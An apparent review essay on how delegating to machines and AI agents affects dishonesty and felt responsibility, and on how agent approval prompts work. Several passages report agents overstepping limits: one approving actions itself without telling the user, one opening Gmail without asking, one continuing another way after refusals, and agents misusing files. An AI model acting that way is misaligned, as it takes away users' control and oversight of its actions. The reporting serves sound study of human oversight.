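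Delegating to machines can therefore increase dishonesty without changing how anyone feels. When a manager tells a human assistant to inflate an expense claim, the assistant may refuse. If an AI agent follows the same instruction, more false claims go out, even if the manager feels equally responsible in both cases.

People can also delegate dishonesty without asking for it, by choosing an agent they expect to be dishonest. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues showed participants how different agents had reported past die rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine than if it was a human.

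### Having ChatGPT hand over the money

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman (2025) had participants play a dictator game, dividing $10 between themselves and a recipient who had to accept the split. Participants could have ChatGPT make the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code, although this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% did so, and they gave the recipient significantly less.

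Tontrup and Sprigman tested whether this happened because ChatGPT seemed able to bear responsibility. In a control condition, they replaced it with a plain computer program that followed the same steps and put the same distance between giver and recipient. The control was also meant to rule out any influence of ChatGPT's advice on the amount given.

Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, and Tontrup and Sprigman found that people who would normally give more were more likely to involve it. This counts against the concern that those who did so were greedier to begin with. The theory of moral costs predicts this finding, since only people with scruples gain anything by having someone else act. But a generally generous person may still have wanted to keep more on this occasion and looked for an excuse, in which case the wish to keep the money came before the delegation.

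People who thought ChatGPT was more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to involve it, as one would expect if they were trying to shed responsibility. This does not show that involving it made them feel less responsible, because a person can hold a machine partly responsible without feeling less responsible herself.

### Letting an AI choose a charity

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, studied a moral decision in which people had no money to gain. Across two experiments, 5,639 people could choose between a $5 donation to protect one child from malaria with a mosquito net and a $7 donation to give vitamin A to seven children, or they could delegate the choice. Some could delegate only to an AI system and others only to another participant. Those who delegated never learned which charity received the donation.

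In the first experiment, mostly with students, 17% delegated to the AI system and 6.75% to the other participant. In the second, with broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. These results show how willing people are to hand over a moral decision, but not that delegation makes them behave worse, because neither charity was the wrong choice.

*Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) describes an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl that seems to contradict this. Only 27% of participants delegated a decision affecting someone else to a computer, while 73% delegated it to a human. But those participants chose between the two delegates, whereas Hüholt and Szech offered each person one delegate or none. Someone who would rather trust a human than a machine may still feel it is wrong to burden another person with a choice she could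 make herself.

Hüholt and Szech argue that people delegate to AI systems to escape responsibility. In their second experiment, some participants knew that the researchers would pay out the donation for one person in ten, and others knew that the choice was hypothetical. A real donation raised delegation to the AI system from 25.9% to 29.7% and lowered delegation to a human from 20.7% to 15.9%. It also led people to rate the AI's capability slightly higher (2.81 instead of 2.63 on a five-point scale), but only if they could delegate to it. Hüholt and Szech think these people were persuading themselves that the AI would choose well, so that delegating would look sensible instead of evasive.

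The reasons people gave in the first experiment fit this less well. Of the 68 who delegated to the AI system, 13 said they wanted to hand over responsibility, as did 12 of the 27 who delegated to a human. The AI system therefore attracted hardly any more people who openly wanted to escape responsibility. But 30 of those who chose it thought it would make a better decision, compared with one of those who chose the human. Hüholt and Szech would answer that this belief is itself the excuse. The higher ratings when the donation was real support them only weakly, because the difference was less than a fifth of a point.

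They also asked people how responsible they wanted to be, how responsible they felt, and how far they had a moral duty to decide. On the combined five-point scale, people who delegated scored 0.76 points lower than people who decided for themselves, and the gap was 0.24 points wider when the delegate was an AI system than when it was a human. Most of that extra gap came from people who kept the decision, who scored 0.16 points higher if the alternative was an AI system than if it was a human. Among people who delegated, scores differed by only about 0.08 points between those who chose an AI system and those who chose a human.

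The ratings also do not show that delegating made people feel less responsible, because people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate. Hüholt and Szech acknowledge this.

### When delegation makes people more generous

Some experiments have found the opposite of what the theory predicts. The German research centre RC Trust (2026) reports first results from a project by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis, who also led the die-roll experiments. In a dictator game, people chose more generously when they delegated to an AI agent than when they played the game themselves, even though they fully controlled how the agent behaved.

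Delegation reduced cooperation in three other games: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by acting selfishly, but both earn less if both are selfish than if both cooperate. In the stag hunt, cooperating pays only if the other player cooperates too. In the snowdrift game, each player would like the other to do the work, but both lose if nobody does it. In all four games, people were more likely to delegate again if delegation had earned them more money than playing themselves. They seem to have delegated at least partly to make money, and not only to ease their conscience.

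The dictator game is the best test of whether delegation makes selfishness feel less wrong, because the recipient can't respond. In the other games, a person may cooperate less simply because she expects the other player, or the other player's agent, to be selfish. People do seem to expect this of machines. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and Suchon, 2022) found that participants wrongly believed artificial agents would contribute less than humans to a common goal.

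Their own experiment also found a benefit from delegation. Members of a group had to contribute enough money to reach a shared target or risk losing what they had kept. Groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when an artificial agent played for each participant. An earlier version, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), explains that participants' only decision was which of five agents to use, made before the game began. Some agents always contributed the same amount, and others adjusted to what the rest of the group did. The researchers labelled the agents only with letters, so nobody could choose one because its name sounded fair.

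Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation works as a commitment device. A person who has chosen an agent can't give in to temptation halfway through or stop contributing because someone else has let the group down. If that is right, deciding in advance can make people behave better in the collective game, where it protects a good intention from later temptation, and worse in the die-roll task, where it spares them the repeated discomfort of entering false numbers.

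The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports similar results from bargaining games, in which people act more fairly when they play through an agent they have programmed. It also notes that most participants in the collective game said afterwards that they would rather play themselves, possibly because the rewards had been so unequal. In Köbis's natural-language experiments, 74% of participants also preferred to do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had asked for cheating, which suggests that people are not eager to have machines act unethically for them.

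The two dictator games with AI agents had conflicting results. In Tontrup and Sprigman's experiment, people who chose to involve ChatGPT gave less, while in Terrucha and Köbis's, people who delegated gave more. ChatGPT only delivered the payment code in the first experiment, whereas people in the second set rules or goals, chose training data or wrote prompts. Setting a policy for the agent may have made them think harder about what was fair, but nobody has tested this explanation yet.

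### Is lower felt responsibility the reason?

People who behaved worse when they delegated may have done so because they felt less responsible, but there are other explanations. One is that people who choose to delegate differ from those who don't. This could explain the result of the ChatGPT game, where participants chose whether to delegate, but not that of the first die-roll experiment, where the researchers decided at random who would delegate.

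People may also delegate because they expect less punishment. *Hiding Behind Machines* reports that decision-makers escape guilt more easily by delegating to machines than to other people. Anyone who expects this has a practical reason to delegate, however responsible they feel. In the die-roll task, though, the rolls appeared on the screen, so participants could assume that the researchers would know if they cheated. Deniability may still have mattered, because setting a dial is harder to call a lie than reporting a false number. Deniability can also help people keep a good opinion of themselves, which is hard to distinguish from feeling less responsible.

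Only some of these experiments asked people about responsibility or guilt:

| Experiment | What people rated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Köbis and colleagues | Their own responsibility and guilt | No clear pattern |
| Tontrup and Sprigman | ChatGPT's responsibility | Higher among people who involved it |
| Hüholt and Szech | Their own responsibility | Lower among people who delegated |
| Kirchkamp and Strobel | Their own responsibility and guilt | No effect of a computer partner |

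In Kirchkamp and Strobel's experiment, people shared a decision with a machine instead of delegating it. Each participant chose between an unequal split (€12 for the participant and €2 for a recipient) and an equal one (€10 each). Some decided alone, while others decided with a human or computer partner, and then the unequal split happened only if both chose it. The computer picked the unequal split as often as people in earlier sessions had. Before they knew the outcome, participants rated from 0 to 100 how responsible they felt for it and how guilty they would feel if the recipient got the smaller amount.

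Kirchkamp and Strobel found no effect of the treatment on either rating, and only a small, non-significant effect on people's choices. According to the summary of the published version (2019), people chose selfishly more often when they shared the decision with a computer or a human partner than when they decided alone. The 2017 conference version by Strobel and Kirchkamp reported a strong effect on felt responsibility, but the later versions do not.

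If people act more selfishly with a partner but don't report feeling less responsible, something else must explain the selfishness. One possibility is that each person's choice matters less, because a selfish choice harms the recipient only if the partner makes the same choice. An earlier experiment by Dana and colleagues (2007) had the same rule but only human partners. In that experiment, 26% chose selfishly alone and 65% did so with a partner.

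The unclear ratings in the die-roll experiments do not rule out that delegating lowers felt responsibility, because cheating itself affects how people feel. For example, honest people might rate their guilt at 1 out of 7, people who cheat when acting for themselves at 6, and people who cheat through a machine at 3. If 5% cheat when acting for themselves, average guilt is 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.25. If 85% cheat when they delegate, it is 0.85 × 3 + 0.15 × 1 = 2.7. The average more than doubles, even though delegating halves each cheater's guilt. Comparing only the cheaters would not solve the problem, because the few who cheat when acting for themselves may feel little guilt about anything.

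A better experiment would hold the outcome constant. Researchers could give all participants the same false report, tell some that it came from their own entry and others that it came from a machine following their instruction, and ask both groups how responsible they feel. The error would need to be one that any participant could plausibly have made, so that the ratings did not depend on who was willing to cheat.

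## How large is a person's share in an aided decision, and do people judge it correctly?

Someone who feels that she contributed little to a result may be right, though studies of delegation often treat low felt responsibility as a fault in the person. To find out, researchers need a measure of her contribution that does not depend on her feelings. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer propose one in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018).

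The model measures causal responsibility, defined as a person's unique share in determining what a human and a machine do together. Below, "share" means this calculated quantity. It differs from felt responsibility and from the duties that come with a job. A night guard, for example, has a duty to protect a building even on nights when nothing he does makes a difference.

### How the model works

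Entropy measures how uncertain a result is before anyone knows it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. Douer and Meyer define a person's share as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action that the human and the machine end up taking, and H(Z) is its entropy. The Ys are the data the machine collected (Y₁ to Yₘ), its analysis of them (Yₐ) and the action it selected (Yₛ). The numerator is the uncertainty about Z that remains once the Ys are known, which the model counts as the person's contribution.

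Suppose an AI system recommends accepting half of all expense claims and rejecting the other half. An accountant follows 95% of its recommendations and departs from them equally often in both directions. He therefore accepts half the claims, and the entropy of his decisions is 1 bit. For someone who knows the recommendation, the only uncertainty left is the 5% chance that he will overrule it:

−0.95 × log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

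His share is 0.29 divided by 1, or 29%. It would be 0% if he always followed the system, because no uncertainty would remain, and 100% if he ignored it completely. The share differs from the percentage of recommendations he overrules, which is only 5%.

Douer and Meyer also calculate a theoretical share, the share a perfectly rational person would have if they knew the machine's accuracy. It falls as the machine gets better at the task and rises as the person does. In their calculations, it drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling the two kinds of case apart, if both weigh the possible errors the same way. A person who is bad at the task can still have a large share if the machine is just as bad.

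### Influence is not merit

An accountant who overrules 5% of recommendations at random has the same 29% share as one who overrules exactly those that are wrong. Someone who decides by tossing a coin has a share of 100%, while someone who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends has a share of 0, because the recommendation makes his decision fully predictable. The share therefore measures only the influence a person has that can't be predicted from the machine's part in the decision.

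*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), also by Douer and Meyer, adds a separate measure of how reasonable a decision was. In their worked example, a system signals a problem. The signal alone implies a 72% chance that the problem is real, while the operator's own observation implies 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, so the operator ignores the signal, but the problem turns out to be real. The operator supplied 79% of the information behind the decision, based on how far the combined estimate lies from each of the other two. Yet ignoring the signal gets the highest possible score for reasonableness, because it was the best choice given what the operator knew.

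A share of 0 can also be misleading, because the accountant who accepts every recommendation could have refused any of them. Chockler and Halpern's older measure sets a person's responsibility at 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's action made a difference. If nothing happens without the accountant's approval, N is 0 and he is fully responsible. Douer and Meyer reject this measure for their purpose because it applies to a single known event and ignores probabilities. But it does show whether he could have stopped a payment, while their measure shows whether he tends to affect which payments go out.

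The result also depends on what counts as the machine's part. Suppose an AI agent proposes one of 1,024 equally likely emails, and its user rejects 5% of the proposals at random. If Z is only whether she approves, the agent's part is always the same ("send this"), so knowing it removes no uncertainty and her share is 100%. If Z is which email goes out, if any, its entropy is about 9.8 bits. Knowing the proposal leaves only 0.29 bits, so her share is 3%. If she approves everything, her share is 0% when Z is which email goes out, but undefined when Z is whether she approves, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

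Either way, the formula attributes the whole proposal to the agent, even though she asked for it. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) instead calculates how much of the information in an AI system's output comes from the user's input. A user who writes a detailed prompt and then approves the result unread could score high on this measure and 0 on the ResQu model.

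The model also assumes that the person and the machine behave the same way over time, but people's behavior changes as they learn or get tired. *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) extends the approach to decisions that unfold over time. It describes a "Responsibility Cliff", in which a change in the person's ability, for example through fatigue, can sharply alter the machine's influence on the decision.

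### What people do and what they think they do

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the theoretical share with people's behaviour and with their own ratings. Sixty students played factory inspectors. On each trial they accepted or rejected a product, shown as a rectangle. Defective products made up 40% of the total and tended to be longer, but their lengths overlapped with those of good products. A red or green light showed what a computer had concluded. Students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good product and lost two for accepting a defective one.

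For half the students, the lengths overlapped so much that a person judging by eye could expect to be right about 69% of the time. For the other half, the figure was about 87%. Every student worked with two aids in turn, one that was right 69% of the time and one that was right 87%. They completed 100 trials with each aid, and the researchers analysed the last 50. Afterwards, students rated from 1 to 7 how much they had relied on the aid and whether they could have done as well without it. The last column of the table combines these answers so that a higher number means a larger contribution by the student.

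| Student's accuracy alone | Aid's accuracy | Theoretical share | Measured share | Student's own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Students contributed less when the aid was better and more when they were better themselves, as the model predicts. The large discrepancy is in the second row, where students had nearly four times the share they should have had. Their extra influence made the results worse. They told good products from defective ones less well than the aid did alone, so they would have done better to copy the light every time, which would have made their share 0.

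In a second experiment, 30 students judged the harder rectangles with two good aids. One aid weighed errors the same way the students did. The other was set so strongly towards catching defects that it also flagged 65% of the good products. With the first aid, the students' theoretical share was 12% and their measured share was 43%. With the overcautious aid, the shares were 73% and 85%. A very good aid can therefore still leave a person much to decide if it weighs errors differently from that person.

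Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their own contribution quite accurately. The ratings ranked the four conditions in the table correctly, and across both experiments the average ratings correlated strongly with the measured shares (0.94). But a rating of 2.5 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular percentage, so students with a 46% share may have thought they had 46%, or 10%. The researchers compared the two scales by normalising the averages, which hides any general tendency to over- or underrate. In the second experiment the normalised averages matched exactly, but with only two conditions the usual normalisation produces a perfect match whenever both measures rise together.

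The ratings depended more on how good students thought the aid was than on how much they had contributed. If this also holds for AI agents, users who overrate an agent may underrate their own part in what it does.

These ratings were about contribution, although the paper calls them "subjective responsibility". Only one question used the word "responsible", which asked whether a human who used the aid "remains responsible for the classification process". In the first experiment, average answers to it ranged from 4.3 to 5.9, higher than students' ratings of their own contribution in the same conditions. The questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but students apparently thought a person could remain responsible while contributing little.

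### How the same share looks to others

Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, repeated the harder task with 30 pairs of students. In each pair, one student did the task while the other sat behind and watched. Again, the students doing the task had too large a share with the good aid (49% instead of 12%). The researchers think these students overestimated their own ability, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the students rated the good aid as clearly better than themselves. They may also have interfered to have something to do, which Douer and Meyer mention as a risk with very capable machines.

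Students who did the task rated their contribution at 4.5 with the poor aid and 2.5 with the good one. Observers rated it at 4.2 and 3.1, a smaller difference. Observers did not rate the contribution higher overall, so this is weak evidence that onlookers generally blame people for what machines do.

A case study in an Israeli dairy found a much larger disagreement, though among only five people. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, examined alerts that signalled a milk tank was empty and needed flushing with detergent. About 99.98% of alerts were correct. Even when the operator suspected a false alert, the tank had a 99.8% chance of being empty. Checking the tank took 15 minutes and cost 750 shekels in lost production, while flushing a full tank cost 5,040 shekels. The best policy was therefore to obey every alert, which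 gives the operator a share of 0.

The researchers then described a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. An operator at the dairy said the person in the story had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the finance chief held the operator fully responsible, and a production worker largely agreed with them.

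Douer and colleagues compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their situation. The managers argued that the operator should have called the shift supervisor, who had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and the calculation did not include that option. But by the study's figures, even a one-minute call would usually have cost more than it saved, because each minute of delay costs 50 shekels and checking a suspicious alert saves about 11 on average (0.00225 × 5,040).

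*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people similarly hold drivers responsible for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided.

### When is low felt responsibility accurate?

None of these experiments used AI agents, but the difference between theoretical and measured share can help explain how people judge their part in what an agent does. A person who feels little responsibility is judging their causal share correctly if even an ideal person in the same position would have contributed little, but not if they could have contributed something and did not notice or did not try.

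Suppose the manager's agent had asked for her approval before emailing the client. If it had asked only "Send the email?", she would have had no information about the attachment. Even an ideal manager could not have done better, so she would be right to feel that she had little part in choosing the file. If the agent had named the file, and she knew that it listed salaries, she would have had information that the agent lacked, and a careful person would have stopped the email. If she approved the email without reading the file name and felt that she had played no part, she would be mistaken.

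Her measured share could be 0 in both cases, so a record of someone approving nearly everything an agent proposes is not enough to tell which case it is. A small share is also not enough to determine whether she is to blame.

When the feeling is accurate, urging her to take more responsibility would mean asking her to feel something untrue about her causal role. Her role would first have to change so that she could see the attachment, have time to open it and be able to replace it. Some evidence suggests that such changes affect how people see the role. In *Don't blame me* (2026), the number of actions open to a person overseeing a system affected ratings of that person's responsibility and causal contribution.

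Giving a person a larger role leads to worse decisions if she has nothing to add, as it did for the students who overruled an aid that was better than they were. A larger role makes most sense when she knows things the agent can't find out, such as which files her staff expect her to keep private.

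## When does approving an AI agent's action leave people feeling responsible?

The most common way to give people a say in what an AI agent does is to make the agent ask first. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agents in public use in April 2026 had users approve or reject individual operations as the agent worked. This is active approval, in which nothing happens until the person says yes. (In a veto window, by contrast, the action goes ahead unless the person stops it.)

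Approving an AI agent's action is a decision, and in the experiments on orders, people who made a decision felt much more responsible than people who passed on someone else's. But a person decides little by approving an action if she can't tell what it will do or has no alternative.

### What an approval step consists of

Approval steps differ in what they show, how much they cover, which answers they allow and how often they appear.

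Coding agents usually show the command they are about to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt displayed a dense script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched for the old and new words. The script changed only that word, but a user who doesn't read such scripts could not have known that. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code setup.py contains.

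An approval may cover a single command, a whole plan or every future action of the same kind. Codex and GitHub's Copilot offer both one-off approval and permission that lasts for a session or longer, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions. For *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval", but even under "Needs approval" it sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, but its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking. An approval step can therefore make users think they have more control than they do.

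Refusing a request does not always stop an agent either. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, but the agent continued another way. The practitioner could not tell whether it was still within the limit those refusals had set.

The number of approvals that agents request varies widely. Wang and colleagues note that one request to reorganise a piece of software can produce dozens of approval prompts, one for each file change and command. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that the agents it reviewed usually worked from start to finish without asking for approval, leaving users to inspect the result.

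### Real and false choices

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues tested how much choice people need to feel responsible. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone in ten 40-second videos. In each video, the drone got into difficulty, for example because of bad weather, and handed control to the participant. Six possible actions appeared on the screen, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. *Give Me a Choice* (2024), which used the same task, gives landing the drone and flying higher as examples of these actions.

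An AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one to choose from throughout. The researchers had scripted the system never to remove the right action, but in the last video every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how responsible they were, how far they had caused what happened and how much they had known.

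People who could select only one action felt less responsible than people who could select from two, four or six. They also felt less like the cause and less well informed. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly on any of these ratings. With about 70 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small difference, but it found no sign that people need more than one real alternative to feel responsible.

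Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove poor options as long as people keep a meaningful choice. But participants with two or four actions made no better decisions than those with six. Only limiting participants to a single action improved their decisions and prevented drone crashes, and it also lowered felt responsibility.

It is unclear whether people with one action held the AI system responsible instead. The paper's summary reports that their ratings of the system were no different from other people's, but its results section reports a significant difference between people with one action and people with six. People with one action rated the system's developer no differently from other people.

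Faas and colleagues warn designers against what they call pseudo-choices, such as adding a second option that no sensible person would pick in order to make users feel responsible. They argue that oversight based on such choices is neither effective nor morally responsible, and that it should not satisfy legal requirements for human oversight. They count the option to reject every action as a false choice, because doing nothing could not save the drone. Participants with one selectable action always had that option and still felt less responsible.

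A more convincing false choice might work better, though. Participants gave their ratings straight after a crash that no available action could have prevented. Those with several actions to choose from felt more responsible than those with only one. They could not know that the crash was unavoidable, and seem to have judged by the options they saw. (They gave their ratings only once, so they may also have been thinking of the earlier flights.) If apparent options are enough to make people feel responsible, a company could use them to make users accept blame for outcomes they could not change.

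An ordinary approval prompt resembles the condition with one selectable action, since the agent proposes one thing and the person says yes or no. But refusing could not help the drone, whereas a manager who refuses to send an email prevents any harm it would have done. Refusing is a real alternative if the email can wait or she can choose another attachment. It is less of one if the client needs the figures in five minutes and the agent offers no other way to send them. Applying the result to email approvals extends it well beyond the study, in which novices flew a simulated drone and a crash had no real consequences.

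### Approving out of habit

A real alternative makes little difference if people don't stop to consider it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of its requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. Anthropic used these figures to argue for replacing most prompts with an automated check it had built, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly.

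A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because if 99 commands in 100 were safe, a careful person would approve 99% of them. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence of carelessness, but a plan contains more to disagree with, and some users may reject one just to ask for changes.

An experiment in the same article provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it never ran anything harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

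The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose and may have taken less care than they would at work. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The decline over a session is less certain than it looks because each tester saw only one planted command. The comparison is therefore between different people, and those who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

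The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers had refused 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding human review would have raised the total to 943, a very small gain given all the interruptions.

Anthropic made the check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans in August, and announced in October that most Claude apps would follow. Actions that pass the check now go ahead without a prompt. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. Ordinary prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Many users had already stopped answering prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips them.

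None of these figures measures felt responsibility. If the dangerous command had wiped someone's files, a tester who approved it might have felt terrible, or might have blamed the agent for proposing it.

Evidence from outside Anthropic also suggests that people approve out of habit. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people who used AI agents said they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined people who review code written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably over time, 65% came to approve more often and 35% less often. The paper attributes the rise mainly to habituation, based on the effort reviewers put into their comments. This is plausible, but reviewers would also have less to comment on if the code had improved.

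*Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Companies should therefore not treat repeated clicks on "allow" as a request to let the agent decide such things in future. The clicks may be an equally poor guide to whether people feel responsible. Someone who pressed "allow" for the sixtieth time that day might barely remember doing so, let alone regard the result as her own decision.

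### Showing what an action would do

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, including some that only demonstrated that an agent could do so. Failures in the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information about what the command would do, with some reports in both groups. People are more likely to report disasters than near misses, so these numbers don't show how often approval fails.

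Even a complete description of an action may not show what is wrong with it. For example, a user might tell an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies full invoices into a report, then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but the agent made its mistake earlier, when it copied the invoices. The manager would face the same problem if her agent had copied staff salaries into a file called "quarterly figures".

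The auditor example comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a better prompt helps people catch such cases. The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of an approval screen, 20 to each. Each participant decided on 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions, making 960 decisions in total.

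| What the approval screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

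The last version quoted the user's original instruction and stated the consequence in a sentence or two, for example that the attachment contained material from the full invoices and would go to the auditor. It did not indicate whether this broke the rules. Participants could open the steps that supported the statement.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After statistical adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the consequence statement than with the log, and the plausible range ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When violations depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either version. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a long chain of events. They also warn that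 people may trust a confident summary that is wrong, though nobody in the study was shown one.

The results probably overstate how well any of these screens would work in daily use. Half of the requests were unsafe, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. People who see one bad request in a thousand are likely to pay less attention. The more informative screens also take 33 seconds each, so a hundred approvals would take 55 minutes, and few people would keep that up.

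The approval experiment didn't measure how responsible participants felt. Better prompts might make people feel more responsible, since the people in the drone experiment who felt less informed also felt less responsible. A manager who has read "the attachment contains staff salaries" and clicked "send" also can't tell herself later that she didn't know, though how she would feel is a guess.

### Answering for code one has not followed

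Programmers who use coding agents often have to approve work they have not followed closely. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed participants about this as part of their experiment, in which most participants failed to fix errors that the automatic checks had missed. One participant understood what the code was supposed to produce but not how all of it worked, and accepted it after running the tests. Another said these tasks felt low-stakes and they would check more carefully if a task were serious. In an earlier round of interviews, a working professional worried that letting something else act on our behalf could turn out badly for us, because we are still responsible for it.

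Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that leaving the final approval to the user is not enough for meaningful human responsibility. Participants' behavior supports this conclusion better than their interviews do. In 65 of 71 cases with a hidden error, participants did more than run the required check, such as testing the program or questioning the agent. But many only reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to "check" its own code, and neither was likely to expose the problem.

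We learn less from the interviews about what approval feels like. The remark about serious tasks, for example, is about how much effort to make, and someone can skip a check and still feel fully responsible for the result. Approval can also go wrong when people have too little choice to feel very responsible, as with the drone overseers who had one option, or when they feel responsible for work they don't understand well enough to judge, as some of the software students surveyed by Pinto and colleagues did with code.

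A visible failure can make people look more closely, but apparently not for long. When the automatic checks had just exposed an error in one task, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors in the next. If a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The drop is consistent with Anthropic's experiment, in which people refused fewer dangerous commands after a long run of ordinary ones.

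### Fewer, larger and clearer approvals

The evidence on attention suggests that agents should ask for approval less often, cover more in each request, and show what will happen instead of which command will run. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, people seem to notice less as prompts accumulate, and they approve fewer unsafe requests when they can see the context. However, no study described above randomly assigned people to approve either one plan or its separate steps. Someone who approves a plan also hasn't seen the problems the agent will run into while carrying it out.

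Zhong and colleagues built a system that avoids part of this problem by moving the approval to the end. The agent works on the user's files as usual, but the system holds back all changes until the user has reviewed them together. It asks beforehand only about sensitive access, such as reading a secret key, because that can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed fewer decisions from the user, and the agent succeeded as often as before (99% of the time). The method works for files, which can be restored, but not for an email that has already reached a client.

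People seem to want approval steps in much the same places. Students in the study by Pochampally and colleagues rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 for emailing a professor and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks, even though one of those was checking which version of an assignment to hand in. The students could look at the chosen file before submitting it, but the agent sent the email without showing them a preview. All 20 named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the email task, and one who had told the agent to send the message still thought it should have stopped for a review first. Email was the only task that sent something to another person, so we can't tell from this study how much the ratings depended on the action reaching someone else and how much on its being impossible to undo.

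People might feel more responsible with fewer approvals if they thought about each decision. They might also feel less responsible, because a manager who approves a plan at nine and returns at noon has had no part in the individual steps. Didion and colleagues recommend designing systems that prompt people to reflect on their responsibility for what a computer does on their instructions. Such a reminder could help before an important email, but if it appeared dozens of times a day, people would probably dismiss it as they do permission prompts.

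No published experiment appears to have varied the approval step of an AI agent and measured felt responsibility. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) came close by varying how much people took part in an agent's planning and execution, but its hypotheses concerned trust and performance. Hossain and colleagues varied the approval screen and measured what people approved. Faas and colleagues measured felt responsibility, but their participants chose from a fixed menu in an emergency and had not asked the drone to do anything.

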